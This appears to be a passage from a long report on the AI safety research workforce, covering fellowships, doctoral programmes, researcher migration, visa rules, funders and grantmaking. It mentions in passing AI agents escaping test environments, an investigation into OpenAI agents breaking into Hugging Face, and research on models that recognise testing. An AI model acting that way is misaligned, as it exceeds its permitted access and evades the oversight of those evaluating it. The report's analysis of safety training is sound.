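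It can be healthy for participants not to continue in safety work after a course. A software engineer who spends three months on safety and returns to an ordinary job has learned something useful, and ARENA counts it as a good outcome when a participant discovers that the work doesn't suit them. The outcome is worse if people leave good jobs because a programme's placement rate led them to expect a post.

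### What employers want changed

Some of the employers MATS interviewed at the end of 2025 wanted to watch candidates for longer. A three-month project often isn't long enough to distinguish people who can do independent research from those who do well only under close supervision, because a good mentor will keep both on course. Other employers wanted four-week work trials, which would produce little research but let them screen four or five times as many people.

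The two groups want to measure different things. Four weeks is enough to see whether someone writes sound code, finishes tasks and gets on with colleagues, but too short to judge research taste, because a poor choice of problem may take months to become apparent. A field that relied on short trials would tend to hire people who work fast on existing projects rather than people who start new lines of research, although employers expect to need the latter more. The claim that each mentor could see four or five times as many people in a year also looks optimistic. Cutting a programme from 12 weeks to four only triples the number, so any further increase would require less supervision per person each week.

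Employers also asked for a standard assessment from each fellow's mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. They learn little from ordinary academic references because, as one interviewee put it, every professor calls their students brilliant. A common form would take little effort and could help good candidates who don't know the right people. But according to the analysis of MATS's data, mentors who rated fellows on four qualities mostly gave similar marks on all of them, and a single overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation. Employers might therefore learn little more from a form with five scores than whether the mentor liked the fellow's work. It would help to ask mentors for examples, such as a decision the fellow made without advice and its result, and to tell employers how generously each mentor usually marks. Both would take more of the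 mentors' time.

Employers suggested that technical fellows practice on large shared codebases. Most fellows write code for their own short project, whereas engineers at AI companies have to understand a system built by hundreds of people and change one part without breaking the rest. AI agents have made this experience more important. The interviewees had seen senior engineers notice when an agent's code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. For governance fellows, the equivalent was a placement in a legislature, agency or think tank, where they could learn how officials make decisions.

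However, working on a shared codebase takes time away from a fellow's own paper, and papers still help people get selected. The MATS analysis found that an applicant's publication record was among the most consistent predictors of later ratings, and recommended that selectors keep using it. A fellow who spends 12 weeks fixing other people's software may be better prepared for a job but have less published work to show. Unless employers give credit for accepted code changes as they now do for publications, ambitious fellows will sensibly avoid the work.

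A programme could combine the short and long formats by giving many people a four-week trial and offering the most promising of them six months or more. MATS already does something similar with its extension, but its first stage lasts 12 weeks and admits few people. Students could risk four weeks on a trial that most candidates will fail, but experienced engineers and research managers, whom employers need more, would often have to resign from their jobs first.

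## University degrees, national programmes and the movement of researchers

A doctorate takes about four years or more, so a student has time to choose a bad problem, recognise the mistake and choose a better one. Fellows on a three-month programme rarely get that experience, because their mentors usually supply the research agenda. A degree also teaches subjects that fellows are expected to know already. ARENA's participants can build a small language model within weeks because they can already program, but nobody learns enough cryptography in a month to design a verification scheme, or enough biology to test a model for weapons risks.

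Universities also produce supervisors, since they generally expect anyone who supervises a doctorate to have one. The field has plenty of junior researchers but too few senior ones, so producing supervisors may be the most useful thing universities can do for it.

### What holds universities back

The shortage of supervisors also limits universities. Few academics publish regularly on safety, and many of those who do are probably students. A student whose supervisor works on something else can still write a good thesis on making models robust, but may have nobody to ask whether the problem matters for AGI.

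Companies hire away some of the researchers who could supervise doctoral students. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked in the United States in 2019 and had papers that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the 87 who were still in the country six years later, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. Many had moved from universities to companies since 2019. Some of them were presumably doctoral students in 2019 who would have left university anyway, so the figures don't show how many professors resigned. A professor who moves to a company may continue doing safety research there, but stops taking doctoral students.

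The cost of computing power is another limit. A doctoral student who used it at the maximum rate MATS allows its technical fellows would need $768,000 over four years. Times Higher Education reported that Britain's first round of AI doctoral centres had £201 million for 1,000 students, or about £201,000 per student for all costs. Few students need the MATS maximum every month, and much good work uses small models. But a student who can't afford to test a method on a large model won't know whether it still works there.

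Universities are also slow to change what they teach. Britain chose the subjects of its current doctoral centres in 2023. Their fifth and last group of students should start in 2028 and finish around 2032, nine years after that choice. Students can adjust their topics, but a centre that hired staff to work on AI in farming can't easily switch to studying AI agents that escape their test environments.

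### Four national designs

The four programmes below are attempts by governments and universities to expand AI training. They fund different things, and none is mainly about AGI safety.

| Programme | Who takes part | What they study | Who pays | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tong class**, Peking University | Selected undergraduates | AGI, with some humanities and early laboratory work | The university, with help from a Beijing research institute | Ethics and governance within a general AI degree |
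| **Centres for Doctoral Training**, Britain | Doctoral students at 16 universities | AI and its applications, over four years | £117 million of public money | One of 12 centres specialises in safe AI |
| **Canada CIFAR AI Chairs** | Professors, who then train students | Whatever the professor works on | The federal government | A minority of chairs, plus separate grants for safety research |
| **African Master's in Machine Intelligence** | Graduates from across Africa | Machine learning, for about a year | Facebook and Google at first | Mostly general AI |

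The Tong class takes its name from the Chinese word for "general" (通). Peking University says the curriculum combines AI with music, art, ethics and social governance, and with applications such as medicine and finance. Students can take graduate courses and enter laboratories whenever they like. Zhu Songchun, the computer scientist who designed the curriculum, said its ultimate goal was to offer "a clear path for students to become AI professionals".

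The early start in research is the most unusual part of the design. Yixin Zhu's *Teaching* lists a directed research course, open only to the Tong class, that runs every semester. In the summer of 2022, more than 90 students from the Tong classes at Peking and Tsinghua universities took a ten-week research course with help from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (Zhu, 2022), and had to present their project plans in English. Someone who starts research at 19 may finish a doctorate with seven or eight years of practice, but most of it will be in building AI unless a laboratory offers safety projects. Zhu also teaches psychology undergraduates a course on the cognitive limits of AI systems, in which students design tests of what the systems can do. This is close to evaluation work and would be easy to add to the Tong class.

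Britain's centres train students in groups rather than each alone with a supervisor. The national funding agency, UKRI, planned five annual intakes from 2024–25 and pays the full cost. At about the first round's cost per place, £117 million would pay for some 580 students, or about ten a year at each of the 12 centres. Costs have since risen, but companies and universities may also contribute, as they did in the first round, when industry paid £78 million of the £201 million.

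According to the University of York (2023), its centre specialises in safe and trustworthy AI, while others cover healthcare, farming, the media and the environment. If the centres share the money equally, York gets 8% of it. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Futures Institute to host UKRI-funded Centre for Doctoral Training in AI* describes a centre for responsible and trustworthy language processing, and counting both centres would raise the share to 17%. The University of Manchester's *University to train next generation of AI researchers* describes a more typical centre, which applies AI to astronomy, biology and materials. Even at York, the director previously researched how to assure the safety of autonomous systems such as robots. That skill is valuable, but York's graduates may know more about certifying a vehicle than about detecting deception in a language model. Britain may therefore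 be using this scheme to train only ten or twenty doctoral students a year in anything close to AGI safety.

Since 2017 Canada's government has funded research chairs through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, to attract and keep AI researchers at institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. The chairs directly address the shortage of supervisors. In the growth model for the field, they lower the share of senior researchers who leave each year, while Britain's scheme mostly increases the number of juniors. Chair holders don't have to work on safety, but CIFAR also runs the research programme of Canada's AI safety institute, so professors who already have students can apply for money to move into the subject.

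The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences started its master's degree in Rwanda in 2018. It brings in lecturers from universities and companies abroad for short periods, so students can learn from leading researchers without moving to Europe or America. A safety course could use the same arrangement, because it is much easier to fly one specialist to Kigali for three weeks than to get visas for thirty students. The weakness is that the visiting lecturers have gone home by the time graduates need doctoral supervisors.

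A government that mainly wanted more safety researchers would probably do best to combine chairs like Canada's with student groups like Britain's, and reserve some of both for safety. In China, the Tong class and similar degrees already attract able students, so the cheapest change would be to add safety projects to the laboratories. Tsinghua is also adding places for AI students, as Global Times' *Tsinghua to expand undergraduate enrollment, prioritizing ‘AI+’ talent cultivation* reported in 2025.

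### Falling enrolment in American computer science

In the United States, by contrast, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges and by 10.4% in graduate programmes in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports that undergraduate programmes have lost 18.4% of their students over two years and graduate programmes 27.1%.

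Undergraduate enrolment appears from the figures to have fallen by about 7% in 2025 and then faster in 2026. Graduate enrolment fell by about 19% in 2025, and its decline has since slowed. Undergraduates are probably reacting mostly to the job market, since companies have cut many entry-level coding posts. Graduate programmes depend more on foreign students, and new foreign enrolment across all subjects had already dropped by 17% in autumn 2025. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also mentions high costs and new limits on federal loans for graduate students.

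This won't leave safety organisations short of junior applicants soon, because fellowships already train far more people than the field has openings for. Across all subjects, master's enrolment fell by 3.7% in 2026 and doctoral enrolment by only 0.5%. If computer science has followed the same pattern, it has mainly lost master's students rather than the doctoral students who could become supervisors.

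The longer-term danger is to the departments. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes colleges that expanded for a boom that is now turning to bust. If they cut academic posts, fewer people will be available to supervise doctorates in any part of the subject, including safety. If they keep the posts, professors with fewer undergraduates to teach might have more time for research students. The outcome will depend on university budgets, and a funder could influence it by paying for posts in safety while departments are looking for income.

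Students are still interested in computer science. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that many want to learn some of it alongside another degree. This may be better for governance, because a law or biology graduate who understands how models work is closer to what several employers lack than another programmer is.

### Where AI researchers train and work

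International students earned nearly 60% of AI-related doctorates at American universities over about a decade, so the United States' supply of researchers depends heavily on who comes and stays. The most useful evidence comes from NeurIPS papers, for which researchers use the place of each author's first degree as a rough guide to origin.

Sheehan and Zhuang give figures for 2019. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports The Economist's analysis of the 2025 conference. The last two rows of the table are calculated by multiplying the first two.

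| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | About 50% |
| Of those, were still or again in China | 37% | Nearly 70% |
| **All authors:** first degree in China, now in China | 11% | About 35% |
| **All authors:** first degree in China, now elsewhere | 18% | About 15% |

The share of authors who began in China and work there has roughly tripled, while the share who began there and work abroad has fallen only slightly. The conference was also much larger in 2025, so the number of Chinese researchers abroad may well have grown. China's rise comes more from researchers who stayed than from researchers leaving American laboratories. The two studies may have sampled authors differently, but the change is too large for that to explain all of it.

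Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that 87 of the 100 researchers were still in the United States supports this reading. Losing 13 in six years is about 2.3% a year, which is low for any profession. But the ten who went to China were unusually influential. They include Yang Zhilin, who took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and then founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution seem to find the opposite, but their sample can't measure how many researchers stay in America. They studied the 356 researchers credited on seven papers by DeepSeek, another leading Chinese AI company. Among those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China, and Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions have a problem keeping the people they train. But most people who write papers for a Chinese company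 will be in China, however many of their classmates stayed in America.

Their stronger finding is that 145 (53.5%) of the 271 authors whose career history they could establish had never worked or studied outside China. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes further and calls the team behind DeepSeek's January 2025 model "entirely educated in China". That is probably an exaggeration, since Johnston and Zegart count 80 authors who had an American affiliation at some point. China can now train frontier researchers at home, but those 80 were the most cited group, so the researchers who went abroad seem to have gained something from it or were better to begin with.

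Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States from all countries has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. Arrivals were therefore still at 55% of their 2017 level a year earlier. New visa policies could have caused much of the latest drop, but some of it may be delay in the data, because people don't always update their profiles or publish soon after they move.

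Counts of total AI talent also conflict. According to Stanford HAI, the United States has more AI talent than any other country, while The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* reports more active AI researchers in China than in America, Britain and Europe combined. At least part of the difference comes from definitions, since Stanford HAI includes developers and The Economist counts active researchers. None of these sources counts safety researchers separately, so they don't show whether safety researchers move more or less than other people in AI.

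### Visas, exit permits and conference rules

In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed charging for Optional Practical Training (OPT), the permit that lets foreign students work in their field during or after a degree. The draft rule, *Optional Practical Training Fees* (DHS, 2026), would charge $70,000 for a first period and $30,000 for any later one. Ma and Hollingsworth (2026) explain in *Trump administration proposes a $70,000 fee for international students to work* that universities would pay the fee. Graduates in science and engineering can normally work for one year and then for two more, so the full three years would cost $100,000.

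If a foreign student at an American university needed OPT to attend MATS, which trains safety researchers, the university would owe a permit fee larger than the programme's stipend and computing allowance combined, and most universities would presumably refuse to pay. The government says the fee would combat fraud and protect American workers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours skilled immigration, argues in *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026) that the fee would devastate the country's most important source of foreign talent. The rule is not final, and universities or employers may challenge it in court.

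Employers have already fought a similar fee on the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. President Trump set it at $100,000 in September 2025, but two federal judges blocked it in 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. gov't proposes 70,000-USD fees for int'l student work program* (2026). In August the department proposed a new fee of $103,265 for visas that count towards the annual quota. Universities and nonprofit research organisations can usually hire outside the quota, so mainly companies would pay the new fee. It might lead a few foreign researchers to choose the universities and nonprofits that most need supervisors.

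A rule that the administration completed in the summer of 2026 stops foreign students from staying longer than four years without federal approval, but many American doctorates take five or six. Doctoral students would have to start without knowing whether they could finish, which is a good reason to choose Toronto or London instead. Hindustan Times' *US universities face international student enrollment decline* (2026) reports that visa delays, stricter screening and uncertainty about work are already pushing students towards other countries. Sunil (2026), in *US international student enrollment drops 9%; Indian admissions also decline*, puts the latest fall in foreign enrolment at 9%.

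China restricts movement out of the country. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that since 15 September 2026 China has been able to stop citizens from leaving if they break its rules on technology exports. Some leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek already needed permission to travel. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Bloomberg reported in late September that officials had extended this requirement to some executives' spouses and children. The requirement isn't a total ban on travel, and Bloomberg's sources didn't know whether it covers every restricted employee's family.

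These rules affect the people who know how China's strongest models work, whom foreign safety researchers would most like to meet. A Chinese professor might still be able to attend a dialogue in London when a DeepSeek engineer could not. Ambitious people may also have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving, according to a Bloomberg assessment summarised by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. A student who would once have taken a doctorate abroad, returned to work in China and kept in touch with both countries may now choose only one of them.

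Conferences are a cheaper way for researchers to keep in touch, but they also depend on trust. On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS published a handbook that would have excluded papers from any institution under American sanctions, including many Chinese companies and universities. Eduardo Baptista of Reuters reported that the China Association for Science and Technology announced a boycott, and that on 27 March NeurIPS apologised and withdrew the rule, which it attributed to a legal misunderstanding. NeurIPS now bars only people and organisations on a much narrower sanctions list.

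The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that after the four days the association still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers when it assesses scientists' work, and that some Chinese researchers decided not to submit because they feared it would harm their careers. The organisers have since made it easier for people who can't enter the United States to attend. The December 2026 conference takes place in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, and NeurIPS (2026) guarantees one place for each accepted paper in its main tracks. But researchers with related papers may be on different continents, so they are less likely to meet.

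Research collaboration between China and the United States had been shrinking for years before this dispute. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that the two countries' collaboration in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China. This is evidence against Yaqi Li's claim that research cooperation has intensified, although Zhang's figures cover all AI research and safety could be an exception. A professor at a leading American public university also told The Wire China that applicants from Tsinghua and Peking universities had become very hard to find.

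### Training at home or building one field

The 2021 Chinese proposal gave priority to local talent, as any government has good reason to do. Regulators need staff who know their own laws and language. A country that relies on foreign universities can lose its supply of experts when another government changes a visa rule. Most students will never study abroad. About three-fifths of the NeurIPS authors who took their first degree in China stayed there for further study, so a safety course at Tsinghua could reach many more future developers than a scholarship to Berkeley.

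The first reason to train researchers internationally is that there are too few supervisors for every country to cover the whole field. A student interested in controlling untrustworthy models may find nobody in their own country who works on it. Shared training also makes later cooperation easier, because researchers already know each other and two institutes can compare tests more easily if their staff learned the same methods. Purely national training could leave each country with experts who don't know whom to contact abroad or whether to believe them.

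Governments worry that they will train a rival's engineers. Yang's career shows that this can happen, but the concern is weaker for safety than for AI in general. If an American university teaches a Chinese student to test models for dangerous behaviour and the student takes a job at Moonshot AI, the United States loses a researcher, but its competitor becomes somewhat safer. If the university teaches the same student to train models more cheaply, it mainly helps the competitor catch up. Degrees teach some of both, and graduates can change subject, so a government can't separate the two perfectly, but it could still exempt safety fellowships and doctorates from its harshest visa rules.

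Newcomers elsewhere complain that most safety fellowships and posts are in the United States and Britain. ARENA, MATS and the largest technical teams in the 2025 count of safety organisations are based there. AI researchers as a whole are distributed differently. Britain has only a small share of them, while China, where about half of NeurIPS authors took their first degree, has very few of the safety staff in the 2025 count. Even if the count misses most Chinese safety researchers, a talented student in Beijing, Bangalore or Nairobi has far fewer openings nearby than one in London.

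Organisers can reply that the mentors live in those cities, and that people learn faster in the same building. This argument is stronger for mentored research than for teaching. A course like ARENA's depends on good exercises and capable teaching assistants, so a university could run one almost anywhere. Mentored research is harder to move, but a senior researcher could spend a term each year in another country and supervise the same students remotely for the rest of the year. Funding these visits would help students who can't get an American visa, and some of them could later supervise others at home.

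## Who pays for training and research

Money for visits like these should be easier to find in 2026 than ever before. Most grants for safety research and training appear to come from a few philanthropic foundations, which expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Governments and AI companies also make grants, but the sums they have published are much smaller.

### Foundations

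The *AI safety funder bulletin* is a regularly updated digest of 11 funders for people who want to apply for grants or make them. The table shows the six largest funders. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving comes from the foundation itself.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it funds in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coefficient Giving** | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Technical research, security and training, mostly through grants it seeks out itself |
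| **Longview Philanthropy** | $60 million | $350 million | Projects it recommends to wealthy donors, plus grants from its own funds |
| **OpenAI Foundation** | None | $250 million | Model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people |
| **Macroscopic** | $30 million | $100 million | Preventing misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
| **Survival and Flourishing Fund** | $35 million | $20–40 million | Reducing existential risk, including through limits on AI |
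| **Schmidt Sciences** | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. The funder's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

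The other forecasts for 2026 are less certain. The total on Longview's website rose by $177 million in the first half of the year, and the bulletin doubled that to forecast the full year. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $130 million in grants, and the rest of the $250 million forecast for it is a guess. Some money is also counted twice, because funders sometimes make grants through each other.

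On these figures, Coefficient supplied about 70% of the money from the 11 funders in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026, even though its giving will nearly triple. None of the 11 is Chinese. A student in Beijing who wanted to work on AGI safety would probably depend on a university or the state for funding.

Totals also depend on what people count as safety. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* found only about $12 million of grants from Open Philanthropy for technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The foundation's own total for that year, $168 million, also covers security, training and other technical work. Transformer discloses that it gets most of its funding from the same foundation.

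Funders differ in what they support and what they avoid. Coefficient rejects some good proposals to concentrate on larger bets and, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, avoids whole categories of project because of its public position. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn's money, is more willing to fund efforts to restrict AI, such as speed limits and off-switches. Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academics, so an independent researcher would do better to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund. That fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 but has been slow to pay while it reorganises.

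### Governments and companies

Governments fund AI safety mainly through their institutes, which employ researchers and make some grants. Britain's AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff. It has also made 20 grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and social systems from AI failures, according to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Australia has given its new institute A$29.9 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute*. Davidson (2026) reports in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* that CIFAR, in Canada, awarded a little over C$1 million to eight projects on social aspects of AI safety.

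AI companies probably spend most of their safety money on their own staff. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company's own researchers concentrate on methods that need its best models and a lot of computing power. It pays outsiders for theoretical and exploratory work, where a company has less of an advantage and where its current methods might turn out to be wrong.

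### How the Alignment Project works

The Alignment Project is the clearest example of governments, companies and foundations paying for safety research together. AISI launched it in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. The first partners included CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and two British research agencies. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's institute and several smaller funders joined later, bringing the total to £27 million (about $36 million), of which OpenAI contributed £5.6 million.

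The partners share a selection process, but they don't all pay into one fund. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) reports that Canada reserved its contribution of up to C$1 million for Canadian research. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects each received C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. Other grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors could buy shares in companies that applied.

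UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out how selection worked:

1. Applicants sent a short proposal and a rough budget. AISI staff judged it on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability, and a proposal had to pass on all five.
2. AISI gave each shortlisted team a research sponsor, who spent about three weeks helping it improve the plan and budget.
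3. An independent panel reviewed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decision. The sponsors took no part in this stage, because they might have favoured the teams they had helped.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. At most 7.5% of applicants therefore succeeded, only slightly more than at MATS, but more than half of those shortlisted did. The timetable allowed eight days for the first stage, so if AISI kept to it, staff judged about 100 proposals a day.

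The 60 projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. They include work at Stanford on making the results of training more predictable, and a study by economists at Yale and MIT of the rules and incentives around AI systems. The ELLIS Institute (2026) reports that the British government is paying five researchers in Germany to spend two years studying how models recognise that someone is testing them. Governments normally prefer to spend research money at home, but this way Britain gets the results without having to find five such researchers in London.

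The scheme's rules favour people who can already do research. Grants can't pay for training or lobbying. They can pay a doctoral student who works on the project, but not for a whole four-year doctorate. Only someone with an employment contract can lead an application. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports on its progress, so a small nonprofit may need savings to take part. If a lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends.

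The Alignment Project's largest weakness is that nobody can rely on another funding round. In February 2026 the UK government promised one for that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. A professor can run an 18-month project on a single award, but would hesitate to take on doctoral students who need four years of support. Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist when the scheme began, now leads Resolution, which has a single grant from Coefficient more than four times as large as the whole Alignment Project.

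### Too few grantmakers

OpenAI's late contribution was easy to use because AISI had already found experts to review the proposals. Most funders don't have a queue of reviewed projects, and they are short of people to choose projects. Coefficient says a lack of staff time is the main thing stopping it from doing more.

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide and distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Both numbers are estimates by Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker. The review's claim that Coefficient probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money is also a guess, though the bulletin's figures, many of them also estimates, support it. The figure of hundreds of millions was about right for 2025 but is too low for 2026, when the 11 funders expect to give about $1.8 billion.

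The bulletin lists 109 full-time staff working on AI safety at these funders, 70 of them at Coefficient. This doesn't contradict Hazell, because not all of these staff choose grants and some teams have grown quickly. Longview, for example, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year. If 60 people choose the grants in 2026, each is responsible for an average of $30 million. The OpenAI Foundation is an extreme case, with two staff for an expected $250 million.

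Good grantmakers are hard to hire for much the same reasons as good supervisors. They need to know the field well enough to spot a mistake in a proposal and to know whom to ask about an applicant. A senior researcher could do this, but would have to give up research that few others can do. One grantmaker told the review's author that foundations often do better to hire a committed young person and wait for them to learn. That grantmaker had started young, which may have influenced the advice. Critics answer that people who have never worked in politics are poorly placed to judge political projects.

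A short-staffed foundation can save time by making larger grants. Coefficient's average grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, according to the bulletin's figures, so the foundation would have needed about 90 grants of that size to distribute what it gave Resolution. Coefficient has also simplified its approvals, and only one person besides the main investigator now has to agree to a typical grant. When the mathematician and Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman wanted to start an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, Coefficient approved the first $10 million 12 days after the first conversation.

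Larger grants suit organisations that Coefficient already trusts. They do less for a newcomer who needs $30,000 to try an idea, because a grant that small also takes a grantmaker's time but moves very little money. Manifund, an online platform, addresses this by letting people outside its staff choose grants independently. With one full-time employee, it made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000. This spreads the work, but the quality of the choices then depends on people whom nobody closely supervises. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes another response, a new fund with a full-time team.

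Better grantmaking alone can't solve a shortage of researchers. Coefficient reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and has encouraged the organisations it funds to offer higher salaries. Higher salaries will help if they attract people from outside the field, but they won't add much research if safety organisations mainly use them to hire each other's senior staff.

### Researchers paid by the companies they study

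A researcher who takes an AI company's money may avoid questions that could embarrass the company, or delay publishing a result that reflects badly on it. The company doesn't have to ask for this, because someone who hopes for another grant, a job or early access to a model can work out what would be unwelcome.

OpenAI says its money doesn't influence how the Alignment Project selects research. The grant funds more of the proposals that AISI had already reviewed, and Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer it. This is a good answer to the worry that OpenAI could choose topics that suit it. OpenAI also supplied only about a fifth of the total funding, so it couldn't end the project by withdrawing.

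The reply doesn't address what researchers expect in the future. The scheme's rules also leave publication rights unclear, since AISI told applicants that any limits on publishing would depend on the project and its funding source. A guaranteed right to publish, with a short delay for dangerous details, would protect researchers better.

Some members of the advisory board have ties to organizations with an interest in the results. Zico Kolter is on OpenAI's board, Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that received one of the grants. These ties aren't evidence of unfair selection, because the advisers aren't described as choosing projects and the rules require reviewers to consider conflicts of interest. The field has so few senior people that a board without such ties would probably know less about the subject.

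Foundation money isn't fully independent of AI companies either. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI's value. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* predicts much more funding for safety if Anthropic goes public, presumably because some shareholders would donate part of their gains. A nonprofit that hopes for those donations has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic, even if it takes no money from the company.

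Refusing all such money would leave the field smaller, and outsiders would still need the companies' permission to study their private models. A more practical aim is for some capable groups to have enough other funding that they can risk offending any one company. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research helped with an independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Coefficient's grantmakers have recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. Readers would have had less reason to trust the investigation if OpenAI had been paying for it.

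### What different kinds of grant buy

The costs below come from particular programmes and leave out different things, so they show only rough proportions.

| Type of grant | How soon it helps | Example of cost | Shortage it relieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fellowship stipend** | Within months | Up to $67,200 for 12 weeks at MATS, with computing | Few, since juniors are plentiful, but it lets employers see people work |
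| **Doctoral scholarship** | After four years or more | About $270,000 per student in Britain's first AI doctoral centres | Future supervisors |
| **Senior post** | As soon as someone takes it | Up to $503,000 a year in salary at METR | Supervisors and research leads |
| **Project grant** | Within months, if the team exists | About £450,000 per project in the Alignment Project | Established researchers from other fields |
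| **Computing grant** | Within weeks | Up to $192,000 a year at the MATS rate | Access to large experiments, mainly for academics |
| **Prize** | When someone solves the problem | Whatever the funder offers | Ideas from people the funder doesn't know |

A course is much cheaper than a fellowship. Coefficient, under its former name, gave ARENA about $1.04 million in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. If that paid for three courses of 27 people, it came to about $13,000 per person.

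Computing grants are quick and easy to supervise, because the funder can see how much a team has used. They are of little use to someone who doesn't know which experiment to run. They can also make researchers dependent on the company that provides them, and the same computers could run capabilities research.

Prizes save grantmakers from predicting who will succeed. They work best when judges can easily recognise a solution, such as a proof or a method that detects hidden flaws in a test model. For vaguer problems, judging entries takes as much work as judging grant applications. Competitors also have to support themselves until they win, so prizes attract people who already have salaries and do little for a student who needs to pay rent.

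### Two ways to spend $10 million

A funder that spent $10 million on fellowships at $67,200 each could support 148 fellows, who would do about 34 years of research in total. The true number of fellows would be lower, because this figure leaves out housing, meals, staff and the mentors' time. At MATS's 2026 ratio of fellows to mentors, the programme would also need about 120 part-time mentors.

The alternative is to build and support three research groups for four years, each with one senior researcher and three doctoral students. Senior salaries at the top of METR's range would cost $6.0 million and the nine students $2.4 million. That leaves about $1.5 million for computing, or $43,000 per student per year, a little under a quarter of the MATS maximum. The groups would do 48 person-years of work, and the budget already includes the senior researchers who would supervise the students.

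If 30% of the doctoral students later became supervisors, as in the growth model for the field, the groups would produce about three new ones. The fellowships would match that if 2% of the fellows became supervisors because of the fellowship. That may be harder than it sounds, because many MATS fellows would probably have entered the field anyway.

The research groups look better only if their leaders are new to safety or would otherwise have left it. If the funder hires them from METR or Redwood, the field gains nine students but loses three supervisors elsewhere. If each leader's salary were halved, the same money would support four groups instead of three, but METR's experience suggests that some posts stay empty even at the full salary.

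Tsimerman's institute also started with $10 million and is trying to recruit established mathematicians. If four of them moved into safety research and took students, the institute would add more supervisors than the three groups are likely to produce, and probably sooner. The mathematicians would still have to learn which mathematical problems matter for controlling AI, and it is too early to know whether the institute can recruit them.

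## Whether people trained now will be ready in time

The mathematicians Tsimerman wants to recruit could do useful safety research within about a year, because they already know how to do research. A student who starts a doctorate in autumn 2027 will finish between 2031 and 2033. Some forecasters expect AI to be able to do that student's job well before then.

### Forecasts and training times

One of the shortest forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the best researchers in the world without AI.

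Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a multiplicative scale, AI is then speeding up progress by a factor of

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7.

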